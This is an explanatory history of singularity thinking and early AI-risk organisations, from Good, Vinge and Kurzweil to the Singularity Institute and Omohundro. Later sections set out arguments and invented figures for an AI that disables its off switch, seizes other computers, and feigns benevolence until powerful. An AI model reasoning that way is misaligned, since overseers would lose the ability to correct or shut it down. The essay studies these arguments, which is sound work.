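# How organisations differed over the technological singularity around 2010, and how they shaped the debate about AI risk

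## What people meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes the world too fast, or too deeply, for people to predict or manage. Most accounts centre on machine intelligence. Around 2010 a few small organisations spoke publicly about the idea but disagreed on what it was. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, thought that smarter-than-human AI might arrive abruptly and do enormous harm. Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched in 2009, taught people to put fast-improving technology to good use. The two were separate organisations despite their similar names. Transhumanists, who think that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing,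 had their own groups and hopes.

Much of what these organisations said goes back to three writers: the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Kurzweil.

### Good: machines that design machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

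Good (1962) had already suggested a simpler version. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then pay many times as much for that of a baby, and a little more for that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The worry about control is older. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled by Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, take control. Good added an explanation of how machines could outstrip people, by designing better machines.

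Good's 1965 argument depends most on its last step, which is also its least secure. If every machine can design a better one, machines will keep improving, but not necessarily quickly or by much. The gains could shrink with each generation, or each generation could take longer to design than the one before. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no figures for the size of the gains or the time between generations. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. His guess that such a machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better.

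### Vinge: a wall across the future

Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. Vinge made this passing remark his main point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and lists four ways it might come: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

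Vinge justified calling this a singularity by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such experiments much faster still would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond the lower animals, and human models of the future would stop working at that point. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

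Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind run at a higher clock speed, from a "strongly" superhuman mind, which differs in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of doggy living, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The singularity's unpredictability comes mainly from the strong kind. Vinge did not apply this unpredictability strictly, though, because the same essay forecasts minds after the singularity that communicate at enormous bandwidth and copy and merge pieces of themselves.

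Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the prediction might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In his notes for a July 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he kept the same date range. Asked whether anyone now knew more about the world after the singularity, he answered no.

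The word predates Vinge's use of it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge commented that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

### Kurzweil: a curve with dates on it

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that enough ordinary technological progress will lead to the singularity. Technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so in his view its rate of progress grows exponentially. Progress with any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method runs out and another takes over. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method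 in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

The evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain this Kurzweil offered a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. Then let spending on computation, *N*, grow exponentially as well, so that *W* grows in proportion to *N* times *V*. Now the growth rate rises exponentially too, and the result is a "double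 exponential". (The closed formula Kurzweil prints at this point grows more slowly than that, but the equation, solved exactly, does give a double exponential.)

However steep, such a curve has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil said there would be no mathematical rupture, only growth that would look like one to people with today's brains. He also rejected the idea that nobody can see past the event. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), he compared forecasting technology to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas can be predicted reliably.

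Kurzweil was confident enough to give dates. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected brain scanning to yield working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and human-level AI to follow by the end of that decade. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he names 2029 as the year he has consistently given for a machine to pass a valid Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

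Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book argues that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing, whereas the changes of the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough. He therefore based the date on a threshold he chose in the growth of hardware. He did expect machines to redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles, but he left some sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which is longer than Good's argument would suggest.

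### Three schools

By the mid-2000s people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), tried to separate them in a 2007 post on its blog. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
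|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
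| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If change is speeding up, smarter-than-human minds may come sooner than intuition suggests. Once they exist, human brains are no longer the only source of technology, which is why the future might differ in kind. Such minds could also do the obvious thing and design better minds. Someone can believe all of this without naming a date or expecting it to happen within a week.

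The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 means predicting what minds beyond ours will do, which the strong event horizon rules out. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace when the thinking happens at the speed of transistors, which the strong intelligence explosion denies. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion also conflict, because if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a rapid climb to superintelligence. The strong event horizon looks the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrated it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a poor player could still have predicted that Deep Blue would beat them.

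Yudkowsky favoured one of the schools he described, and not everyone fits his scheme neatly. Kurzweil, for example, includes the explosion school's self-redesigning machines in a forecast of accelerating change. The distinctions are still useful. Yudkowsky plainly drew them out of irritation, both with people who mashed the schools into "Singularity paste" and with readers of second-hand coverage who missed all three and thought some crazy nerds had invented a religion. The confusion lasted, and Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, opened a chapter on the intelligence explosion by explaining what they were not claiming, because the public associated "singularity" with ideas they did not want to defend.

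### Doubling, and doubling faster

If some measure of machine capability doubles every two years, its growth is a steady exponential. If the machines do the research and each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. That growth is explosive, because any number of doublings would fit within four years.

| Doublings | Capability | Time at a steady two years each | Time when each takes half as long |
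|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4× | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8× | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16× | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024× | 20 years | a day and a half short of 4 years |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 40 years | two minutes short of 4 years |

The times in the last column add up as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Steady growth follows 2^(t/2), which is finite for every *t*, while the shortening loop follows 4/(4 − t), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 4 and has no value there. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, and neither Kurzweil's exponential nor his double exponential has one.

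Nothing physical can follow the second curve to its end, because experiments and factories take time, and matter and energy are finite. These limits rule out infinite growth, but growth can still be very fast. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 46.5 months, and capability then doubles monthly. It reaches a millionfold increase in a little over five years, compared with forty at the steady pace. If a millionfold is also the ceiling, the curve flattens there, forming an S-curve with an extremely steep middle.

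The outcome depends mostly on the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the ratio is one half, growth explodes, and if it is exactly one, growth is steadily exponential. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the last, because the easy discoveries are made first, twenty doublings take about 13,000 years, assuming the first takes two. Good's argument does not establish which case applies. Kurzweil's data are only partly relevant, because the doubling times shrank over ninety years in which people did the designing and spending on computers kept rising.

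### The terms and the questions

Writers on AI call the jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI a takeoff. A hard takeoff is very fast, like the shortening loop, and a soft takeoff spreads over years or decades. Writers also disputed how gradual or how local a takeoff would be. They usually assume it starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's name for AI whose goals reliably benefit humanity, close to what researchers now call aligned AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

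The organisations of 2010 disagreed on four questions, to which the three writers had already given incompatible answers. One was whether the singularity is a steep stretch of a long curve, a limit to prediction, or a feedback loop in machine design.

People also disagreed about how likely the singularity was and how soon it would come. Kurzweil predicted it for 2045. In 2010 Vinge still called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. The Singularity Institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would come. It suspected that AI was a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law alone would not solve.

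People also disagreed about whether the singularity would go well without special effort. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to look to unenhanced people like "transcendent servants" and to remain part of human civilisation, though he took some dangers seriously, especially engineered viruses. Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad", with extinction one possibility and perhaps not the worst. He had little faith in safeguards because he thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement. He also thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competitors would build machines without them.

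Finally, people disagreed about whether to hasten the singularity, steer it or delay it. Good's paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge believed that competition between nations and firms made prevention hopeless, but that people could still set the conditions in which the singularity began. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that people relinquish certain technologies. Kurzweil disagreed, arguing that a ban would drive the work underground and make it harder for responsible scientists to get the tools for defence.

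## The first organisations, 1986 to 2005: from hastening the singularity to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about a singularity as quickly as possible. The institute grew out of an older network of futurists who had taken up the idea more loosely. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that most of the obvious ways to bring one about would kill everyone.

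### Foresight, the Extropians and the transhumanists

K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. The singularity was a side issue for Foresight, but in his book *Engines of Creation*, published the same year, Drexler argued that AI systems able to do engineering would enormously speed up technological progress. He also warned that self-replicating molecular machines could destroy life on Earth.

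The philosopher Max More helped start the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell. Extropians hoped to live indefinitely and expected great advances in computing, life extension and nanotechnology. More's principles didn't commit them to any particular technology or policy, so they didn't have to believe in a singularity. More argued in 1998 that economic and social constraints would slow any sudden leap. Much of the early argument about superhuman AI and nanotechnological war took place on the institute's mailing list. The board closed the institute in 2006, calling its mission "essentially completed".

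Two more philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more academic. The association's FAQ treated the singularity as a conjecture on which transhumanists disagreed.

Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, defined "singularitarian" in 1991 as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky started a Singularitarian mailing list in March 1999, and on 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he published *The Singularitarian Principles*. It narrowed the definition to people who think the singularity is possible and good for the world, and who work towards it. Kurzweil's 2005 book broadened it again to cover anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

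### The Plan to Singularity

On the same New Year's Day, Yudkowsky posted a much longer document to the Singularitarian, Extropian and transhumanist lists. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than people and redesigns itself until it surpasses them. Those dates were his deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies", though he did not think them the most likely ones. He described the document as a way to change the future rather than predict it.

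He based the deadline on what he called "current rate, no singularity" time, his estimate of when each technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace without help from other breakthroughs. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040. He expected nanotechnology to bring a scramble for weapons and then a war that could wipe out humanity. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. AI was due after nanotechnology, but he thought it was cheap to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, while uploading was much harder to speed up. He concluded that humanity's way to survive was to develop AI first.

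The war is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. He guessed his dates by adjusting experts' guesses. The molecular weapons he feared had not arrived by 2010.

Yudkowsky also explained how to choose between plans by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war 30% of the time and to a singularity 50% of the time, while another gives 20% and 45%. The first action is better if only singularities count, but the second is better if a war is more than half as bad as a singularity is good. He said he never used the arithmetic itself, only rough orders of magnitude. The example leaves out the possibility of a singularity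 that kills everyone, and he wrote that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

#### An industry to build it

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He therefore wanted volunteers to build the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had built the operating system Linux, and companies to build products on top of it. He expected companies to join because the AI would help programmers write and debug code, and information technology then accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. Each improvement in the AI's ability to work on programs would also bring it closer to improving itself. The last step in the plan was a seed AI running on rented supercomputers.

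His best precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise some of its own rules of thumb and had produced original results in game-playing and chip design. He also wanted to keep Moore's law going, and to encourage software that needed enormous computing power so that somebody would build the machines to run it.

Almost none of this existed. Flare, the programming language he proposed, consisted of half a megabyte of private notes, and he apologised for promoting "aggravated vaporware". He guessed that the work would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to last three years. With $100 million to $1 billion, he thought, a Singularity Institute might beat the nanotechnology deadline. He expected most of the money to come from rich people in Silicon Valley. Foresight, by comparison, had spent $404,000 in 1997.

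#### Publicity and the law

Yudkowsky planned to seek publicity in stages. He would first look for programmers and donors among readers of the technology site Slashdot and of science-fiction magazines, expecting to need at least a thousand readers for every useful recruit. Once the institute looked respectable, it would try to win over Silicon Valley through magazines such as *Wired*. It would approach the general public only when it had to. He thought introductory articles could leave out the most alarming ideas, provided that a reader who went on to the full story would not feel deceived. In the safest future he could imagine, politicians and television never took an interest, but he thought this improbable because the idea was too powerful to stay within a technical minority.

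Yudkowsky proposed to resist any regulation of AI and, if that failed, to evade it. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Contributors might have to submit code anonymously, using encryption. "In short, we may need to go underground," he wrote. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program across the internet, largely because it would give legislators something to attack.

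In his plan, Yudkowsky treated last-minute caution as a danger. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is ready, but the institute's directors, who had thought the singularity sounded cool, lose their nerve. Worse, they start demanding changes to its design, such as "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules that restrain robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Yudkowsky wanted to leave such decisions to the engineers. If the board interfered, the staff could take the open code and start again elsewhere. He thought someone who understood the AI intimately would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

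### Bill Joy and the option they rejected

In April 2000, three months after Yudkowsky posted his plan, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. He also warned that these technologies might require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, and pointed to the American decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence that they could.

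Joy and Yudkowsky both thought that nanotechnology might end humanity, and that it was more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it lacked the natural obstacles that nuclear weapons face. They disagreed about whether restraint could work. Yudkowsky's rule was to assume that at least one member of any large group will do the thing you are worried about, so a ban would only remove careful people from the race. He also thought the present situation was unstable and would end when people either destroyed themselves or invented better minds, and that waiting made self-destruction more likely.

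Joy's precedent shows that governments sometimes renounce a weapon. It is weaker evidence about technologies that also promise cures and profits, which Joy was asking people to give up too. Taken strictly, Yudkowsky's rule also counts against a race to build AI, because one careless builder would be enough to ruin it. He had not yet applied the rule to AI.

### The institute changes its plan, then its aim

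*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000 and names Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky as the founders. The institute gave its purpose on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

Within weeks of the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so a private team could build it in three stages, without an industry or open source. Concern about danger played no part in the change. This first revision made the project faster and more closed. It also weakened his safeguard against a meddling board, which had relied on anyone being able to take the code and leave. The institute kept Flare for a while, launching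 its development in July 2001 and cancelling it in 2003.

The change of aim first appears in spring 2001. In April the Singularity Institute announced a book-length draft, "Friendly AI", on the Extropian list, and Yudkowsky (2001) asked for comments before the launch. On 3 May Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that used the murderous machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of its opposite. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June. Drexler, by then Foresight's chairman, endorsed it as a start on filling "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in people's thinking about the future.

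The book treats benevolence as something engineers must design. Yudkowsky argued that they should plan for the worst case, as a bridge-builder plans for ten times the expected traffic. The worst case for AI was a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI able to rewrite its own goals, and no second attempt after a fatal error. He also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely kind. He argued that designers could not rely on keeping the AI ignorant, deceiving it or locking it up, because those methods would fail once it became much smarter than its designers.

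He divided the problem into three parts. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is being able to learn what is right, and structure is wanting to learn it. He thought structure was unique to Friendly AI, and he gave it priority because programmers would almost certainly make mistakes. An AI that wanted to be corrected could recover from a wrong instruction, but one given only a list of prohibitions would keep any error in the list.

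One proposal was a "controlled ascent", in which the young AI counts the improvements it has made since its programmers last checked on it. At 50,000 it stops pursuing further growth and calls them, and if the count still reaches 51,000 it suspends itself until they arrive. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept the reason for the rule, because an AI that merely put up with the rule would have cause to remove it.

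Much of the old haste remained. Yudkowsky thought that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a designed mind need not share that tendency. He concluded that a successfully Friendly AI should "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and to the greatest physical power it could get. He expected it to become a kind of operating system for the solar system, which he called the Sysop, and to make it impossible to harm people without their consent. He preferred this to many independent superintelligences because sooner or later one of them would be an aggressor. This is a strong argument against relying on many AIs, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on the first. In the policy chapter he marked regulation and relinquishment as harmful and selective support as helpful.

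### From optimism to alarm

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that people in his field would one day look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". He no longer showed that confidence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He now said the hard part was designing a goal that an AI would keep as it modified itself and that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

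He compared this with what he called the easier problem of wiping out humanity, and listed ways to solve it. One was to try things until some worked and combine them into a self-improving system, without necessarily understanding them. Another was directed evolution. A third was brute force, which Moore's law made easier every year. He added that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

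He had recommended several of these measures himself in 2000, but by 2004 he expected them to lead to extinction. He had wanted many private organisations to try out ideas on a shared AI architecture, and he had wanted to protect Moore's law. He had also said that if nanotechnology came first, the most effective single response would be to have already designed a "brute-force seed AI" to run on molecular computers.

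Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed that a superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act only where those wishes strongly agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it holds a diamond, so handing it to him gives him what he chose but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky thought the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and that if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, it should stop safely and visibly.

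This is more a statement of aims than a design. Yudkowsky called the process for working out people's wishes "something complicated" and said that his measures of disagreement and uncertainty were provisional. He also warned readers against spending time on the question, because a designer's good intentions would make no difference to the outcome without a technical solution.

He still intended to build a self-improving AI. In the essay he imagines his group finding the money and people to finish before anyone else "throws something together" that can only improve itself. In 2000 he had wanted to finish before nanotechnology arrived, but now he wanted to finish before careless AI projects did. The later argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default grew out of this concern about careless projects.

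### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

The documents suggest that the change was gradual, beginning in late 2000 or early 2001 and largely complete by May 2004, although secondary accounts often date it to 2005. In announcing the April 2001 draft, the Singularity Institute wrote "Hence the eight months" before listing the draft's contents. If that refers to the time the writing took, the work began around August 2000, just after the founding. The tax return for 2000 uses the word "Friendly", but it is weaker evidence for so early a date than it looks, because the institute could not have filed it until 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing the book or had finished it.

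Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right, so he planned to take a seed AI to the point where it could "decide what to do next" and warned people not to interfere. By his account, he first treated the chance that he was wrong as remote but worth insuring against. He then conceded the point gradually, while finding new reasons for the same project. He accepted only later that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goal its design contained, whether or not people would call that goal moral. Timelines dates this "naturalistic awakening" to between 2000 and 2003.

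His later account matches what he wrote at the time, though memoirs often make a change of mind look neater than it was. In the 2001 book he worried that AI might have unfriendly goals but still wanted to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, as one would expect of someone halfway through changing his mind.

The institute's concern with the dangers of AI became visible to outsiders in 2005. In February it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That year, according to Timelines, it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It changed the stated purpose on its tax forms only in 2007, to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI.

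### John Smart's Accelerating Change conferences

While Yudkowsky was revising his plans, John Smart was running the Acceleration Studies Foundation, originally called the Institute for Accelerating Change. The foundation had no plan to build anything, but it held three Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford from 2003 to 2005, where futurists, technologists and business people discussed where fast-improving technology was heading.

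Smart saw acceleration as a natural process that began long before humans existed. Stars, living things, brains and computers had each processed information faster than what came before, using less space, time, energy and matter. He compared this to the growth of an embryo, in which the details vary but the main stages arrive in order. On this view, machine intelligence beyond the human level was a likely next stage, which people could study and slightly influence but probably could not prevent.

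This view left activists with less to do. If the singularity is a stage of development, nobody needs to race towards it, and there is some reason to expect it to go well, since most embryos develop normally. But the comparison is the argument's weak point, because biologists can observe many embryos, and evolution has had many generations to weed out developmental paths that fail. Smart had only one planet's history to go on, and a smooth record so far does not show that the next stage is safe.

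The Singularity Institute held its own first public conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006.

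## The Singularity Institute, 2006 to 2011: the case that superintelligence is dangerous by default

In 2006, the year of the first Summit, Yudkowsky finished drafting "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter on how advanced AI might end humanity or save it. In an email titled *Two draft papers*, he asked readers of the Extropian, transhumanist and AGI mailing lists to report gross mistakes while he could still fix them. In the August 2006 draft, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers such as climate change and nanotechnology.

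Two shorter works completed the case. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, explained to AGI researchers why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might do harm. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues then condensed the whole argument into a few pages for the institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

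The Singularity Institute argued that a superintelligence, a mind far smarter than any person, would have enormous power over the world. Its goals could be almost anything, but most goals would give it reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. Its builders would find it very hard to specify goals acceptable to people. It might also become powerful too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

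### Power and motive

Yudkowsky thought people underrated AI because the word "intelligence" makes them compare Einstein with other people, when they should compare people with mice. On a scale from amoeba to human, he wrote, the village idiot and Einstein fall within one small dot. He rejected the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, because intelligent animals invented guns. Early humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks.

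This is good evidence that intelligence is a source of power, but weaker evidence that one clever machine could overpower everybody. People took many thousands of years to get from caves to tanks, and they did it by working together and building on what earlier generations knew. An AI might make up for a lack of time and collaborators by thinking faster and running many copies of itself, but that is a further assumption.

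Yudkowsky also argued that being able to do something gives an AI no reason to do it. He called the mistake of assuming otherwise the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, as in the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He said pessimists made this mistake when they assumed that a powerful AI would choose to wipe people out, and optimists made it when they assumed that it would choose to cure diseases.

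Yudkowsky thought people guessed what an AI would want by imagining what they would want themselves. When the psychologists Barrett and Keil asked people about God, their subjects firmly agreed that God can attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described him dealing with one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's place, and they also made it humanlike, though less strongly. Yudkowsky concluded that people picture an AI as a kind of person even when they know better. All humans share one basic mental design because they belong to one species, whereas two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

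Engineers choose their designs, so we cannot infer which minds they will build from the variety of minds that are possible. Yudkowsky replied that choosing well takes understanding. A civil engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they chose a design whose strength they can calculate. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would combine whatever worked without understanding it, and he expected them to believe without good reason that the result was friendly.

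Yudkowsky compared this with alchemy. His example was the early hope that layered neural networks would become intelligent if trained by backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the rapid progress such networks made from 2012 onwards. Yudkowsky's comparison did little to anticipate that success, but his worry about powerful systems that nobody fully understands has held up much better.

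### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

Omohundro supplied the motive that the cheesecake fallacy leaves out. In March 2008 he spoke at the first AGI conference, in Memphis, about a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript he approved, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however its makers built it. He argued that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

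To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose the robot can play 10,000 games before it wears out, and there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off before it begins. It could try to disable the switch, which would work 90% of the time, but if it failed the owners would switch it off for good. It could also take over other people's computers and play twice as many games.

| What the robot does | Chance it stays on | Games if it stays on | Expected games |
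|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch and other computers alone | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Disables the switch | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Takes over other computers | 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Does both | 90% | 20,000 | 18,000 |

The robot does both without fear or hatred. It does not consider the people whose computers it takes, because nobody included them in its goal. The rows would be in the same order if the numbers counted digits of pi or patients cured. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point about energy, arguing that an AI would be dangerous even without malice if it found a better use for the world's solar, chemical and nuclear energy than keeping people alive.

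If the robot had only a 20% chance of disabling the switch, it would leave the switch alone, because trying would yield 2,000 expected games and not trying would yield 5,000. The same goal of maximising expected games would therefore lead a weak robot to cooperate and a strong one to resist. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe AIs might pretend to be benevolent until they became powerful, in which case good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of good behaviour later.

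The owners could not easily change the robot's goal either. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, explains that the robot would resist being given checkers as a second goal because it would end up playing less chess. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. A robot facing destruction might accept a changed goal that still included some chess, and Carl Shulman, later one of the institute's visiting fellows, pointed out that a system might gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting its enemies know. Omohundro also thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. A system that would play better chess after rewriting its code would treat the ban as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do the work.

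Burden and colleagues describe later work by Nate Soares and others that found problems with making the robot value being switched off, however high or low that value is set. The figures above can illustrate this. If the robot values shutdown as much as 8,000 games, it still prefers to stay on and play 10,000. If it values shutdown as much as 12,000, it has reason to provoke its owners into pressing the button. If it values shutdown at exactly 10,000, it is indifferent between the two, but it now has reason to gamble. Suppose a reckless scheme gives it an even chance of 20,000 games or none. If the scheme fails, the robot can get itself switched off and still receive the equivalent of 10,000 games, so the gamble is worth 15,000 on average, compared with 10,000 for playing on as normal.

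#### Does every clever machine calculate like this?

Omohundro based this view on the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent must behave as if it were maximising the average value of some score, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and end up no better off. Competition removes the mistakes that rivals already exploit, and Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for and remove the rest.

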